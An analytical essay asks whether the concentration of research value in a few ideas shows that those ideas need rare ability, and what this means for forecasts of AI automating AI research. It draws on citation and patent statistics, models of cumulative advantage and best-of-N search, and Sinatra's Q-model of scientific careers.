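# Does heavy-tailed research value imply heavy-tailed cognitive difficulty?

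## The argument from a few valuable ideas to rare ability

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the scientific and engineering work that improves them. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) is the report of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It applies the term to any use of AI that speeds up this work, and reserves "full automation" for the case in which AI systems drive the whole process. Automated AI research matters for AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach some level of capability. Better systems could do more of the research that produces their successors, so each generation might arrive sooner than the last.

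Some forecasts place this within a few years. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) gives a probability of at least 60% that by the end of 2028 some AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report tentative extrapolations that have AI completing months-long research projects by mid-2028. They also say that tasks that resist automation, among other things, could slow the process, but concede that nobody has good data on which tasks those will be.

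One sceptical reply is that having very good ideas is such a task. The argument starts from heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are common enough that a few cases can make up much of the total. Book sales are distributed this way, and one bestseller can outsell the rest of a publisher's list combined. The tallest person in a crowd of a thousand, by contrast, adds almost nothing to the crowd's combined height. The sceptic holds that research value is also heavy-tailed. Research value is how much an idea advanced its field, judged afterwards by a stated measure such as citations, patent revenue or training compute saved (the computing power a better method saves when developers train a model).

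Cognitive difficulty, by contrast, is how much ability it takes to have an idea, given the knowledge and tools of the time. It is defined relative to the time because an idea that was very hard to have in one decade can become easy in the next, once somebody has built a missing tool. Luck is variation in an idea's value that its author could neither control nor foresee. Research taste is skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue before their results are known.

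### The four premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. A few ideas account for most research value.
2. Having those ideas takes ability that few researchers possess.
3. Current AI systems and their near successors lack that ability.
4. Without such ideas, AI research cannot speed up much.

The conclusion is that AI will not automate AI research soon enough to shorten timelines.

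Premise 3 is hard to check directly. Toner and colleagues rank AI research tasks in four levels, which from lowest to highest are software and hardware engineering, conducting experiments, ideation, and strategy and leadership. They knew of no benchmark for the top two levels, which are the ones premise 3 concerns. Whether the premise holds also depends on the date. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that in March 2026 AI did 1% of the company's research and development work on its own, with people supervising only at a high level, and that by August the share had reached 26%. These figures cover research work of every kind, so they don't show how well AI does on the exceptional ideas. The newsletter Normal Tech described the poor performance of leading AI agents on open-ended AI research as an unresolved bottleneck in 2026, but left open whether it is on the critical path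 to self-improving AI.

Premise 4 rests on Amdahl's law, from computer science. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *k* times faster and doesn't change the rest, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*) times faster. With *p* at 80%, even infinitely fast AI gives only a fivefold gain, because the other fifth still takes as long as before. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (2023) illustrates the same limit with a toy economy that produces only essays and buildings. A hundredfold boost to writing might do no more than double that economy if construction stays at its old speed. In one of the models that Toner and colleagues describe, AI takes over coding and experiments but cannot come up with new research programmes, so overall progress stays at the pace of the people who can.

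Applying Amdahl's law to valuable ideas is complicated because the law is about time, while premise 1 is about value. Suppose that conceiving the decisive ideas takes 5% of a research project's time. By the same formula, automating the other 95% could speed the project up as much as twentyfold, even if AI contributed none of those ideas. The importance of the ideas is therefore not enough to support premise 4. It must also be true either that conceiving them takes a large share of the time or that faster experiments don't make them come sooner. Toner and colleagues also describe an "expanding pie" model, in which researchers keep finding new kinds of contribution that only humans can make, but progress may still be very rapid. On that model, timelines shorten even though AI falls short of full automation.

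### What premise 2 adds to premise 1

Premise 1, about how value is spread across ideas, does not by itself establish premise 2, about what it takes to have them. For example, a hypothetical field might have 1,000 researchers of exactly equal ability, each of whom has one idea a year. Each idea has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being worth 1,000 units and is otherwise worth 1. The field averages one big idea a year, and in a year with exactly one, that idea supplies about half of the field's total value (1,000 units out of 1,999). Premise 1 is true of this field, but premise 2 is false, because every researcher was equally likely to have the big idea. An AI system with the same ability as these researchers would have big ideas as often per attempt as they do.

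To get from premise 1 to premise 2, the argument must also assume that differences in value between ideas come mainly from differences in the ability needed to have them. It would be enough for the sceptic if this held for the most valuable ideas, so that a researcher of ordinary ability had almost no chance of producing one. The assumption may well be true, but luck, timing, access to resources or being first to try something at scale could each produce the same concentration of value. To the extent that they do, premise 1 does not support premise 2.

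Concentrated results and difficulty can occur together or apart, as four familiar cases show.

| | A top result takes rare ability | A top result takes no rare ability |
|---|---|---|
| **A few results make up much of the total** | Prize money in professional tennis | Winnings in a lottery |
| **Results lie close together** | Elite marathon times | Envelopes filled by hand in an hour |

A list of payouts alone would not show whether they came from the tennis tour, where winning takes rare ability, or from a lottery, where it takes luck. Very few people can run an elite marathon time, yet their times differ by only a few per cent. Similarly, if research value were spread fairly evenly, each idea might still take rare ability, so the sceptic's opponents would not refute premise 2 by refuting premise 1.

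### Who argues this way

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) recorded the reasoning in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 people, interviewed the 25 researchers who accepted in August and September 2025, and published the results the following March. They found seven of the 25 through a literature search for papers on self-improving AI and automated research, and eight through workshops at the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR. The other ten came through professional contacts and earlier interviewees, whom they asked to suggest people with different or opposing views. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. The sample was not random, and one author developed the themes alone, with no check on whether a second reader would have sorted the transcripts the same way. The interviews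 are therefore better evidence of which arguments researchers use than of how many use them.

Fifteen participants, including both optimists and sceptics about automation, distinguished research ideation from execution, and they often expected ideation to be harder for AI. Some said AI lacked creativity, and others said it lacked research taste. A person can think ideation is hard without having any view on how value is distributed across ideas, so these opinions alone don't amount to the argument from concentrated value.

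Participant 17, a PhD student, argued that research ideas have a "long tail", in which most are mediocre and a minority are highly impactful. The participant thought that evaluating ideas well enough to pick out that minority would be incredibly difficult for AI, because human experts with decades of experience struggle to do it and machine-learning models tend to learn the mode of their data, or the most typical case, rather than the exceptions that matter here. The participant also thought that groundbreaking ideas require "a deeper level of intelligence" than brainstorming easy ones.

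The two parts of that reasoning are in tension. Participant 17 also said that there is often no way to predict that an idea will shift a paradigm before it does. If that is true for everybody, human experts lack the skill too, and the long tail begins to look like the lottery, with the cost of testing ideas as AI's only handicap. If a few experts can predict somewhat better than their colleagues, their research taste is the rare ability that premise 2 requires. Finding out whether anyone has such foresight requires tests rather than interviews. Participant 17 also did not fully accept the sceptical conclusion. When asked about milestones, the student described an AI system that does research and finds a markedly more efficient way of pre-training (the first and largest stage of training a language model), and expected this within one or two years.

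Two participants thought the bottleneck was validation, because AI systems can already generate many ideas and the hard part is telling the good from the bad. On this view, the scarce ability in premise 2 is judgement, and invention may be easy. This also changes what would count against premise 3, since a system that produced one excellent idea among a thousand poor ones would help little if testing each of them took an expensive training run.

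Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, makes the inference without stating it in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025), where he argues against forecasts of runaway automated research. He argues that AI systems are heading towards rapid trial and error on narrow signals, such as a model's error rate or test score, which makes a model a bit better. In his view, such improvements are not the type of idea that led someone to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model that was far larger than its predecessors, or to scale up the reinforcement learning behind o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Lambert moves from the importance of GPT-3 and o1 to a special kind of thinking behind them, but he gives no separate reason to believe that the thinking was rare. His own example from the laboratory suggests luck instead. While working on a set of models called Tülu 3, his team found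 that a small dataset meant to teach instruction-following also improved mathematics and reasoning, which he calls a lucky find.

### The strongest form

The best case for moving from premise 1 to premise 2 comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who rejects the sceptical conclusion. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, he estimated that perhaps one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in biology. Those proportions are close to those of the invented field above, where everyone had equal ability, so the estimate alone does not establish premise 2. Amodei recognised this and offered further evidence.

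His main observation is that a tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, "suggesting skill and not random search". In the invented field, where everyone is equally able, about 3% of researchers would have a big idea over a thirty-year career, and only about one in seventy of those would ever have a second. If repeat discoverers are much more common than that in real science, luck alone can't explain it, and something lasting must set them apart. That could be ability, but it could also be another lasting advantage, such as a well-equipped laboratory.

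Amodei adds that many discoveries could have come years earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realize that it could serve as a general tool for editing genes. Successful projects were also often scrappy or afterthoughts, which suggests to him that ingenuity mattered more than massive funding. These are a biologist's impressions, not counts. He also says that some discoveries waited for years because the scientific community would not support promising directions, which is a lack of support as much as a lack of insight.

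In AI research, the strongest form of the argument rests on the track record of a small group of people, and no longer on the shape of a distribution. These people keep having the ideas that matter, often with few resources and often years after the ingredients were available to everyone, so the scarce input is ability. AI systems learn from typical work and improve fastest where a quick score is available, which prepares them poorly for ideas whose worth shows only later. Because those ideas set the direction for everything else, researchers who only code and run experiments faster soon run short of things worth trying.

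Amodei accepts the part of this argument that concerns human discoverers but draws the opposite forecast from it. He thinks major discoveries in biology could come at least ten times as fast with many more talented and creative researchers, and he expects AI to supply the talent. His essay assumes an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, which in effect denies premise 3. Premise 2 therefore supports a forecast of slow progress only if premise 3 also holds for the whole period of the forecast.

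## How concentrated research value is, and what can cause it

Premise 1, that a few ideas account for most research value, is the easiest of the four to check, because researchers have counted citations and patent income for decades. Both measure value only indirectly. Citations measure attention, which a paper can attract without advancing its field. Patent income is what an invention earned its owner, and leaves out its value to everyone else.

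### Citations

Redner, in *How Popular is Your Paper?*, counted the citations that 783,339 scientific papers published in 1981 had received by June 1997. They had received 6.7 million in total, between eight and nine per paper on average. But about 47% of the papers had none and more than 80% had ten or fewer, while 64 papers had over 1,000 each and the most cited had about 8,900. These counts imply that the 19% of papers with more than ten citations received at least 60% of the total.

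Citing habits differ widely between fields, so Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of citation distributions*, divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. On that scale, an aerospace engineering paper with 20 citations ranks above a developmental biology paper with 100. After this adjustment, the distributions for 14 disciplines were nearly identical, and a lognormal distribution fitted them well. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of a quantity follows a normal distribution, so a paper is as likely to get more than ten times the median as less than a tenth of it.

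The spread they found, a variance of 1.3 in the natural logarithm, implies that the top tenth of papers gets about 44% of a field's citations and the top hundredth about 12%. The spreads for individual disciplines imply between 39% and 52% for the top tenth. Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011) repeated the analysis on a larger scale in *Universality of citation distributions revisited* and found quite a few fields that depart from the common curve, so 44% is only a typical figure.

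The shape of the distribution among the very top papers is less certain. It may be a power law, also called a Pareto tail, in which the share of papers with more than *x* citations falls in proportion to 1/*x*ᵃ. A smaller *a*, the tail exponent, means a heavier tail. Derek de Solla Price, who studied citations in the 1960s, argued for a power law, and the 1981 papers Redner studied fit one with *a* close to 2. With that exponent, a quarter as many papers reach 2,000 citations as reach 1,000. But *Citation Statistics From 110 Years of Physical Review* (Redner, 2005) found that a lognormal curve was a better fit for 353,268 papers from one family of physics journals. Some older claims of power laws also rest on fitting a straight line to a graph with logarithmic axes, a method statisticians have since found unreliable, as *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity* (2016) recounts.

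A larger problem is that, as Radicchi and his co-authors warn, a citation often does not reflect the merit of the cited work and may not be meant to. Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011), in *Theory of citing*, traced misprints in citations and argue that many citers may not even have consulted the paper. Two people are unlikely to make the same mistake in a page number independently, so a repeated misprint suggests that one citer copied the reference from another's list. One celebrated physics paper had 4,301 citations, 196 of them with misprints. There were only 45 distinct misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. If those 45 were original errors and the other 151 were copies, about 23% of the misprinted citations came from somebody who had looked at the paper itself. The same calculation, with a small correction, gave between 11% and 58% for the twelve papers studied. Simkin and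 Roychowdhury estimate that, overall, citers copy 70–90% of citations from other papers' reference lists.

That estimate probably overstates how many people cite without reading. A researcher who has read a paper may still copy the reference to save typing, and Simkin and Roychowdhury concede that they cannot rigorously rule this out. The twelve papers they studied are also all famous works of physics, because less famous papers don't collect enough misprints to analyze. Still, some citing is plainly careless. Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, describes a nonexistent paper that received 400 citations. A publisher had invented it to show authors how to format a reference.

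Highly cited work still tends to be better work. Simkin also found that 27% of the winners of the Abel Prize, a leading award in mathematics, were among the most cited 0.93% of mathematicians, about thirty times the proportion expected by chance. But the difference between a paper's 1,000 citations and another's 10 is poor evidence of how much more the first paper advanced the field.

### Patents

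Financial returns are a more concrete measure of value, and they are more concentrated. In *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, Scherer and Harhoff (2000) found that the top 10% of inventions captured between 48% and 93% of total returns, depending on the sample. They add that a funder cannot remove the resulting uncertainty by backing many projects, because the total return depends so heavily on whether the portfolio includes one of the few large successes. *Apportioning value in patent portfolio license and sale agreements* reports a 1998 study by Schankerman in which a lognormal curve again fitted best in all four technology groups, and most patents had very little private value.

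If "a few" means a tenth and "most" means more than half, premise 1 is true of many sets of inventions and not quite true of citations in a typical field. Both measures are far more concentrated than human height or running speed, so the sceptic can ask what causes this without settling the exact threshold.

### What counts as one idea

Some of the concentration can come from how people measure value. For AI research, the natural measure is training compute saved, and the choice of scale matters a great deal. A method's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Suppose a training run originally needed 16 units of compute, and a laboratory adopts four improvements in turn, each with a compute-equivalent gain of two.

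| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Compute saved per run (units) | Increase in what a fixed budget buys (multiples of the original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Third | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Fourth | 2 | 1 | 8 |

All four improvements are equally valuable when measured by the factor. The earliest accounts for 8 of the 15 units of compute saved, or 53%, and the latest for only 7%. But the latest accounts for 53% of the gain when measured by how much more training a fixed budget buys. Because the gains multiply, adding them up makes one improvement look dominant, and which one it is depends only on the order in which they arrived.

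The results also depend on what counts as one idea. If the first three improvements had appeared in one paper under one name, that "idea" would account for three of the four halvings, or three quarters of the progress, even on the scale where all four are equal. It also matters whether failed attempts are counted. If the laboratory also tried 96 things that achieved nothing, then 4% of its ideas produced all of the value, but without the failures the value looks evenly spread. Similarly, 19% of all the 1981 papers in Redner's data received at least 60% of the citations, but those papers make up 36% of the ones that were cited at all. Attempts to divide the gains in language-model training among particular methods involve all of these choices.

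How value is accounted for can't explain all of the concentration. Patent returns are measured in money, which can be added up without any argument about scale, and they are the most concentrated of the figures above. Even so, a forecaster who hears that a handful of ideas produced most of the progress in AI should ask how the person making the claim divided up that progress.

### Multiplied factors

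Where research value really is concentrated, rare ability is one possible cause. Three other processes also produce concentration, even when ability is not heavy-tailed.

William Shockley (1957) measured researchers' output by their publications in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*. He found that some produced new science at least fifty times as fast as others, a much wider range than in running speed. The logarithm of the publication rate followed a normal distribution, so the rate itself was lognormal. Shockley described a process in which factors multiply, which could produce such a distribution.

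His explanation was that a paper has to clear a series of hurdles. The blog post *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers* lists the eight abilities he named:

- thinking of a good problem
- working on it
- recognising a worthwhile result
- deciding when to stop and write up
- writing adequately
- profiting from criticism
- being determined enough to submit the paper
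- persisting with changes that the journal asks for

If each ability sets the chance of clearing one hurdle, the rate of publication is proportional to the product of all eight. Somebody who is 50% better than a colleague on every ability publishes 1.5⁸, or about 26 times, as much. If the eight contributions added up instead, the same person would publish only 50% more. An advantage of 10% on each factor is enough to double output. The distribution is lognormal because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve. Redner gives the example of the sizes of rock fragments after repeated hammering.

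On this model, a person whose output is 26 times as large need not have 26 times the ability in anything. This doesn't refute premise 2, because being good at everything at once may itself be rare. If the eight abilities were independent, only one researcher in 256 would be above the median on all of them. But a team can assemble a rare combination of ordinary strengths from several people, which it can't do with a talent that only one person has. The model also implies a limit on automation. A factor close to zero brings the whole product close to zero, so an AI system that was excellent at seven of the tasks and hopeless at the eighth would achieve little unless people did the eighth.

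Shockley's evidence is about how much people publish, so applying it to the value of single ideas is an extrapolation. The value of an idea might well be a product of factors too, such as whether it is correct, how widely it applies, how soon others can use it and whether the necessary equipment exists. Several of these have little to do with the ability of the person who had the idea. *Heavy-tailed probability distributions in social sciences* (Klebanov and Kuvaeva, 2023) models investors who are equally talented and begin with the same capital. Each investor's capital is multiplied by a random return every period until the business stops being profitable, which happens at a random time. If the business is profitable on average and the runs are long, the final fortunes approach a Pareto distribution. Multiplication can therefore produce a heavy tail from differences in luck as easily as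 from differences in skill.

### Cumulative advantage

Several readers of the blog post suggested another explanation for Shockley's figures, that early success brings money, students and attention, which bring more success. In this process, called cumulative advantage, what is already successful gains further success more easily, whatever its quality. Price coined the term and adapted the mathematics from earlier models by George Yule and Herbert Simon.

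In a simple version for citations, each new citation goes to a previously uncited paper with probability 1 − *c*. With probability *c*, the citer instead copies a reference picked at random from all those already in print. A paper with *k* of the *N* citations so far therefore gets the next one with probability *ck*/*N*. A paper with 100 citations is ten times as likely to gain another as a paper with 10, even if the two are equally good.

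The rule determines the shape of the distribution. The number of papers with exactly *k* citations rises whenever a paper with *k* − 1 gains one, and falls whenever a paper with *k* gains one. Once the proportions stabilize, the number of papers with *k* + 1 citations divided by the number with *k* equals *k* / (*k* + 1 + 1/*c*). For large *k*, the number of papers with *k* citations is therefore proportional to 1/*k*^(1 + 1/*c*), so the share with more than *k* citations has a Pareto tail with exponent *a* = 1/*c*. Simkin and Roychowdhury derive the formula for the spread of misprints, which follows the same rule. If half of all citations are copies, *a* is 2, the value Redner found for papers from 1981.

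That match is less impressive than it looks. The misprints suggest copying rates of 70–90%, and at those rates the formula gives an exponent between 1.1 and 1.4, a much heavier tail than the real one. The simple rule also ignores the fact that papers tend to attract fewer citations as they get older. Simkin and Roychowdhury also found that a basic copying model makes the oldest papers the most cited, whereas real papers of the same age differ enormously in citations. They changed the model so that each scientist picks a few recent papers, cites them and copies some of their references, which does produce a power law among papers of the same age.

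Citation records also provide direct evidence that citations attract citations. Redner grouped physics papers by how many citations they already had and counted how many more each group received in 2000. The rate rose almost in proportion to the existing count, as the rule requires. But a paper's quality may explain both its past citations and its new ones. Records of real papers cannot easily separate the two explanations, because they don't show how the same paper would have done with a different early count.

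In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts got round this by creating several histories of the same market. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, and showed them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants chose songs to listen to, rated them from one to five stars and could then download them. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The experimenters divided the rest at random among eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world. The experimenters used downloads by the people who saw no counts as a measure of each song's quality.

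In all eight worlds, success was more unequal than among people who chose without seeing the counts. It was also less predictable, because the same song could do well in one world and poorly in another. In the first run of the experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random positions. The second run strengthened the social signal by listing them with the most popular at the top, and both inequality and unpredictability increased. Quality did matter, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

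This is good evidence that social influence can turn modest differences in quality into large and partly arbitrary differences in success. How much this matters for research depends on how value is measured. The designers of a training run can test whether a method saves compute, and a method that halves the compute needed does so whether or not it is popular. Popularity can therefore distort citation counts much more than it distorts compute-equivalent gains. It could still affect real progress indirectly, because more people refine and build tools for a method that catches on early, and that method may end up better than a neglected rival that started out equally good. Its value would then be real, but the originator's ability would explain only part of it.

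### Many draws from a skewed distribution

A heavy tail can also arise when equally able people try things whose payoffs are very unequal. Each attempt is then like a draw from a distribution, and the largest payoff depends on how many draws people make.

Suppose payoffs have a Pareto tail with exponent *a* and minimum value *m*. The chance that one draw exceeds *x* is (*m*/*x*)ᵃ, so among *N* independent draws the expected number above *x* is *N* × (*m*/*x*)ᵃ. The best draw is roughly the value of *x* at which this number equals one, which is *m* × *N*^(1/*a*). With *a* = 2, a hundred times as many draws give a best result ten times as large, without any increase in ability.

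Redner's data on papers from 1981 illustrate the formula. With *a* = 2, the top paper should have √*k* times as many citations as the paper ranked *k*. The 12,000th most cited paper had about 85 citations, and multiplying by √12,000 gives about 9,300 for the top paper, which actually had about 8,900. This isn't an independent test, because Redner fitted the exponent to the same range of papers, but it shows how large a gap the formula can produce between the best of many attempts and a very good one.

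The effect could be stronger for inventions. If the returns in Scherer and Harhoff's samples followed a pure Pareto distribution, *a* would be about 1.5 where the top tenth had 48% of the total, and just over 1 where it had 93%. A hundred times as many draws would then multiply the best result by between 23 and 86.

How fast the best result grows with the number of draws depends on the distribution's tail. The table gives the approximate best of *N* draws from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.25, a lognormal distribution with median 1 and the spread that Radicchi and colleagues found for citations, and a Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and *a* = 2.

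| Draws | Normal | Lognormal | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.58 | 14 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 | 69 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.19 | 226 | 1,000 |

With normal payoffs, going from 100 attempts to a million improves the best result by less than 40%. With lognormal payoffs, the best result becomes about 16 times as large, and with Pareto payoffs, 100 times as large. Each hundredfold increase in attempts multiplies the Pareto result by ten, but it multiplies the lognormal result by about five the first time and a little over three the second. The dispute about whether citations follow a power law or a lognormal curve therefore matters in practice, because the value of making a very large number of attempts depends on which is right.

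These differences bear on one argument against relying on AI systems to search for ideas, which is that generating more proposals and picking the best gives worse than logarithmic returns for most sensible distributions of ideas. If returns were logarithmic, each hundredfold increase in proposals would add the same amount to the value of the best one. The argument is correct for normal payoffs, where the best draw grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of *N*. In the table, successive hundredfold increases add 0.35 and then only 0.26. The same increases add 55 and then 157 for lognormal payoffs, and 90 and then 900 for Pareto payoffs, so returns in both cases are much better than logarithmic.

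A sceptic who accepts premise 1 can't use this argument as it stands, because premise 1 says that research value has a heavy tail. The sceptic could change the argument to avoid this problem in two ways. One is to hold that an AI system draws from a thinner-tailed distribution than people do. The PhD student whom Field and colleagues interviewed suggested something similar, that machine-learning models tend to learn the most typical case. The other is to measure progress by the logarithm of value, which is reasonable where gains multiply. The logarithm of a lognormal payoff is normally distributed, so the returns to more proposals are then worse than logarithmic.

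The argument and the best-of-*N* formula also depend on two assumptions that may fail. The first is that each proposal is independent of the ones before it. A researcher or an AI system can build on earlier proposals and so do better than independent draws would. The second is that somebody can tell which proposal is best. If that requires testing every proposal, then *N* is the number of experiments a laboratory can run, and generating ideas faster makes no difference. Experiment compute (the computing power available for testing research ideas) would then limit progress, whether the ideas came from people or AI systems.

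### Why the distribution cannot settle the matter

Suppose two fields have 1,000 researchers each, and the value of one year's ideas has exactly the same Pareto tail in both. In the talent field, the value of a person's idea depends only on ability, which has a Pareto tail, so each person's idea is worth the same amount every year. In the lottery field, everyone is equally able, and the value of each person's idea is drawn at random each year. The fields would look the same on a graph of one year's values, but the next year's results would make it obvious which was which. In the talent field the same ten people would be at the top again, while in the lottery field an average of only 0.1 people would be in the top ten both years.

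Economists and statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that more than one explanation fits the data equally well, however much data there is. Klebanov (2017) gives a mathematical example in *One look at the rating of scientific publications and corresponding toy-model*. In his Equality model, all scientists have the same distribution of output, and differences in their citations come from chance in publishing and citing. In his Elite model, scientists differ in ability, so each has a different probability of having a manuscript rejected by a journal. Data can separate the two models if the rejection probability in the Equality model is fixed. If it varies at random, for instance because journals differ in strictness, the formulas for the two models become identical, and citation counts cannot show whether an elite exists.

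His real examples are ambiguous in the same way, on a small scale. The publication counts of 22 members of a mathematics department in Prague ran from 1 to 278, and a few were far above the rest. Klebanov suggests that the leaders may be better qualified, may have sent their work to different kinds of journal, or may have been working for longer. Others have proposed career length as an explanation too. *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (2012) describes a model in which scientists stop working on a subject with constant probability. The time they spend on it then varies by chance, and their output has a power-law tail. *Publish or perish*, an analysis of scientific productivity, attributes the tail in one large database of authors to scientists with long careers.

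Repeated success by the same person is one kind of data that can do better, because it separates the talent field from the lottery field. Redner found that two physicists, Walter Kohn and Philip Anderson, had each co-authored five of the 100 most cited papers in the *Physical Review* journals, which chance alone explains poorly. But the counting problem returns, because Kohn's two most cited papers introduced the same formalism and could be counted as a single idea. The same reasoning can be applied to whole careers with the Q-factor, which measures how much a scientist's papers as a group exceed the norm.

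Repeated success is weaker evidence for premise 2 when reputation can cause it. Simkin simulated 1,000 equally talented scientists who published 25 papers each. The chance that others copied a citation to a paper rose with the logarithm of its author's total citations. In over half of the simulations, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most cited papers. If citations had been random, the probability of this would have been only 0.2%. Repeated success is stronger evidence when the measure of value doesn't depend on reputation, such as compute saved in a test that others can repeat.

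If several teams independently reach the same valuable idea within a few months, no single member of those teams was indispensable to it. The idea may still have been hard, since all of the discoverers may have been exceptional. To judge how hard it was, we would also need to know how many others with the same knowledge and tools tried the problem and failed.

Changes in resources can test whether researchers were limited by resources or by ability. If the same researchers start to have much more valuable ideas after their budget for experiments grows, then a shortage of resources was holding them back and their ability was already sufficient. Under the best-of-*N* formula with *a* = 2, ten times as many experiments should make the best result about three times as large. A similar test is to follow researchers who change laboratories and see whether their success continues or depended on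 their old equipment and colleagues. In both cases, funders and laboratories choose people who already seem able, so a comparison of rich and poor laboratories would mix the effects of ability and resources. The most useful cases are therefore those in which researchers gained or lost money or computing power for reasons unrelated to them.

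## Luck and ability in scientific careers

The most direct test of premise 2, that having the best ideas takes rare ability, is whether the same people keep having them. Amodei could offer only his impression that they do. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) used counts instead of impressions in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*.

They began with the 236,884 physicists who published in the *Physical Review* journals between 1893 and 2010, and selected the 2,887 who had published for at least 20 years, with at least ten papers and at least one every five years. They measured a paper's impact by the citations it received from the same journals in its first ten years. They then checked their findings on scientists in six other disciplines, from biology to economics.

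### When the best paper comes

Most of the physicists published their most cited paper within 20 years of their first. Sinatra and colleagues found that this timing depended only on how many papers the physicists wrote at each age, so it can be explained without a decline in ability. When they numbered each physicist's papers in order, the most cited one was equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence. When they shuffled the citation counts among each physicist's own papers, the most cited papers came at the same ages as before. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, and John Fenn won one for work he published late in life, after Yale had forced him to retire.

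Sinatra and colleagues call this the random-impact rule. It concerns only the order of papers within one career, so it isn't evidence that all scientists are equally able. If every paper by one physicist got ten times as many citations as every paper by another, each physicist's best paper could still come at a random point in their career. The rule does count against the idea that scientists get better at having important ideas with practice, because if they did, their best papers would tend to come late.

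*Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2020) equates the random-impact rule with the equal-odds rule, which it traces to a 1984 paper by the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton. Under the equal-odds rule, every work has the same chance of success, so the number of hits depends on the number of attempts. This can be read as a claim about one person's works over time, or as a claim that prolific scientists have more hits than other scientists only because they make more attempts. The random-impact rule supports only the first claim.

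The claim that a scientist's most cited paper falls at random in their career is only approximately true. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) reports that the most cited papers of university faculty did not fall at random in a sample aligned by the year each person received tenure, though they did in every comparison sample. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) describes periods in which a person's best works come close together. The single best work still falls at random because a streak can start at any point. But a work produced during a streak is more likely to be the person's best than one produced outside it. Sinatra and colleagues had found no such rise in citations around a physicist's best paper.

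Programmers' careers also depart slightly from the rule. In *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) used public records from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They measured the impact of a person's contribution to a project by how many other software packages came to depend on it. On a scale where 1 is the end of a career, the biggest success came at 0.548 on average, slightly earlier than the 0.562 expected if timing were random. The difference appeared under every measure of impact they tried, but it was small. Only two to four careers in a hundred would have to change for the rule to hold exactly. They suggest that early works simply get more attention.

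### The Q-model

Sinatra and colleagues first tried a model in which each paper's citation count is a random draw from the same distribution, whichever physicist wrote it. The model failed. Physicists whose other papers were well cited had better-cited top papers than it allowed, and the average number of citations to a physicist's top paper didn't rise with their number of papers as it predicted. Simkin argues that Sinatra and colleagues calculated one of the model's curves incorrectly. With his correction, the curve comes much closer to the data but still fits less well than the model they adopted instead.

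In that second model, the Q-model, a paper's ten-year citations equal *Q* × *p*. *Q* is fixed for each scientist, and *p* is a new random draw for each paper from the same distribution for everyone. The logarithm of a paper's citations is then log *Q* + log *p*, so a scientist's *Q* can be estimated from the average logarithm of their papers' citations. With the values that Sinatra and colleagues fitted, a physicist whose papers typically get about six citations has the median *Q* of 2.5, and one whose papers typically get 25 has a *Q* of 10.

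*Q* is stable over a career, which is the repeated success that Amodei described. Sinatra and colleagues took 823 physicists who had each written at least 50 papers and estimated *Q* separately from the first and second halves of each physicist's papers. For 95% of them, the two estimates differed by no more than chance would produce.

The fitted values also contradict the equal-odds rule when it is used to compare different people. *Q* and the number of papers have a correlation of about 0.34, so a physicist who writes twice as many papers as another has, on average, a *Q* about 20% higher. Prolific physicists therefore do slightly better per paper.

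### How much a high Q helps

Sinatra and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.93 for log *p* and 0.21 for log *Q*. The two are uncorrelated in their model, so the variances add up to 1.14, and *p* accounts for 82% of the variance of log citations.

These figures also show how much likelier a physicist with a high *Q* is to write a top paper. The top 1% of all papers begins 2.33 standard deviations above the average, which is 2.33 × √1.14, or 2.48, on the logarithmic scale. For a physicist with the median *Q*, all of that has to come from *p*, whose standard deviation is √0.93, or 0.96. *p* must therefore be at least 2.58 standard deviations above its average, which has a probability of 0.5%.

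Now take a physicist whose log *Q* is two standard deviations above average, which puts them in the top 2.3%. Their *Q* is 2.5 times the median and contributes 0.92 of the 2.48. The draw needs to supply only the remaining 1.57, or 1.63 standard deviations, and the probability of that is 5.2%. A top-1% paper is therefore about ten times as likely from this physicist as from a median one. (The calculation assumes that everyone publishes equally often.)

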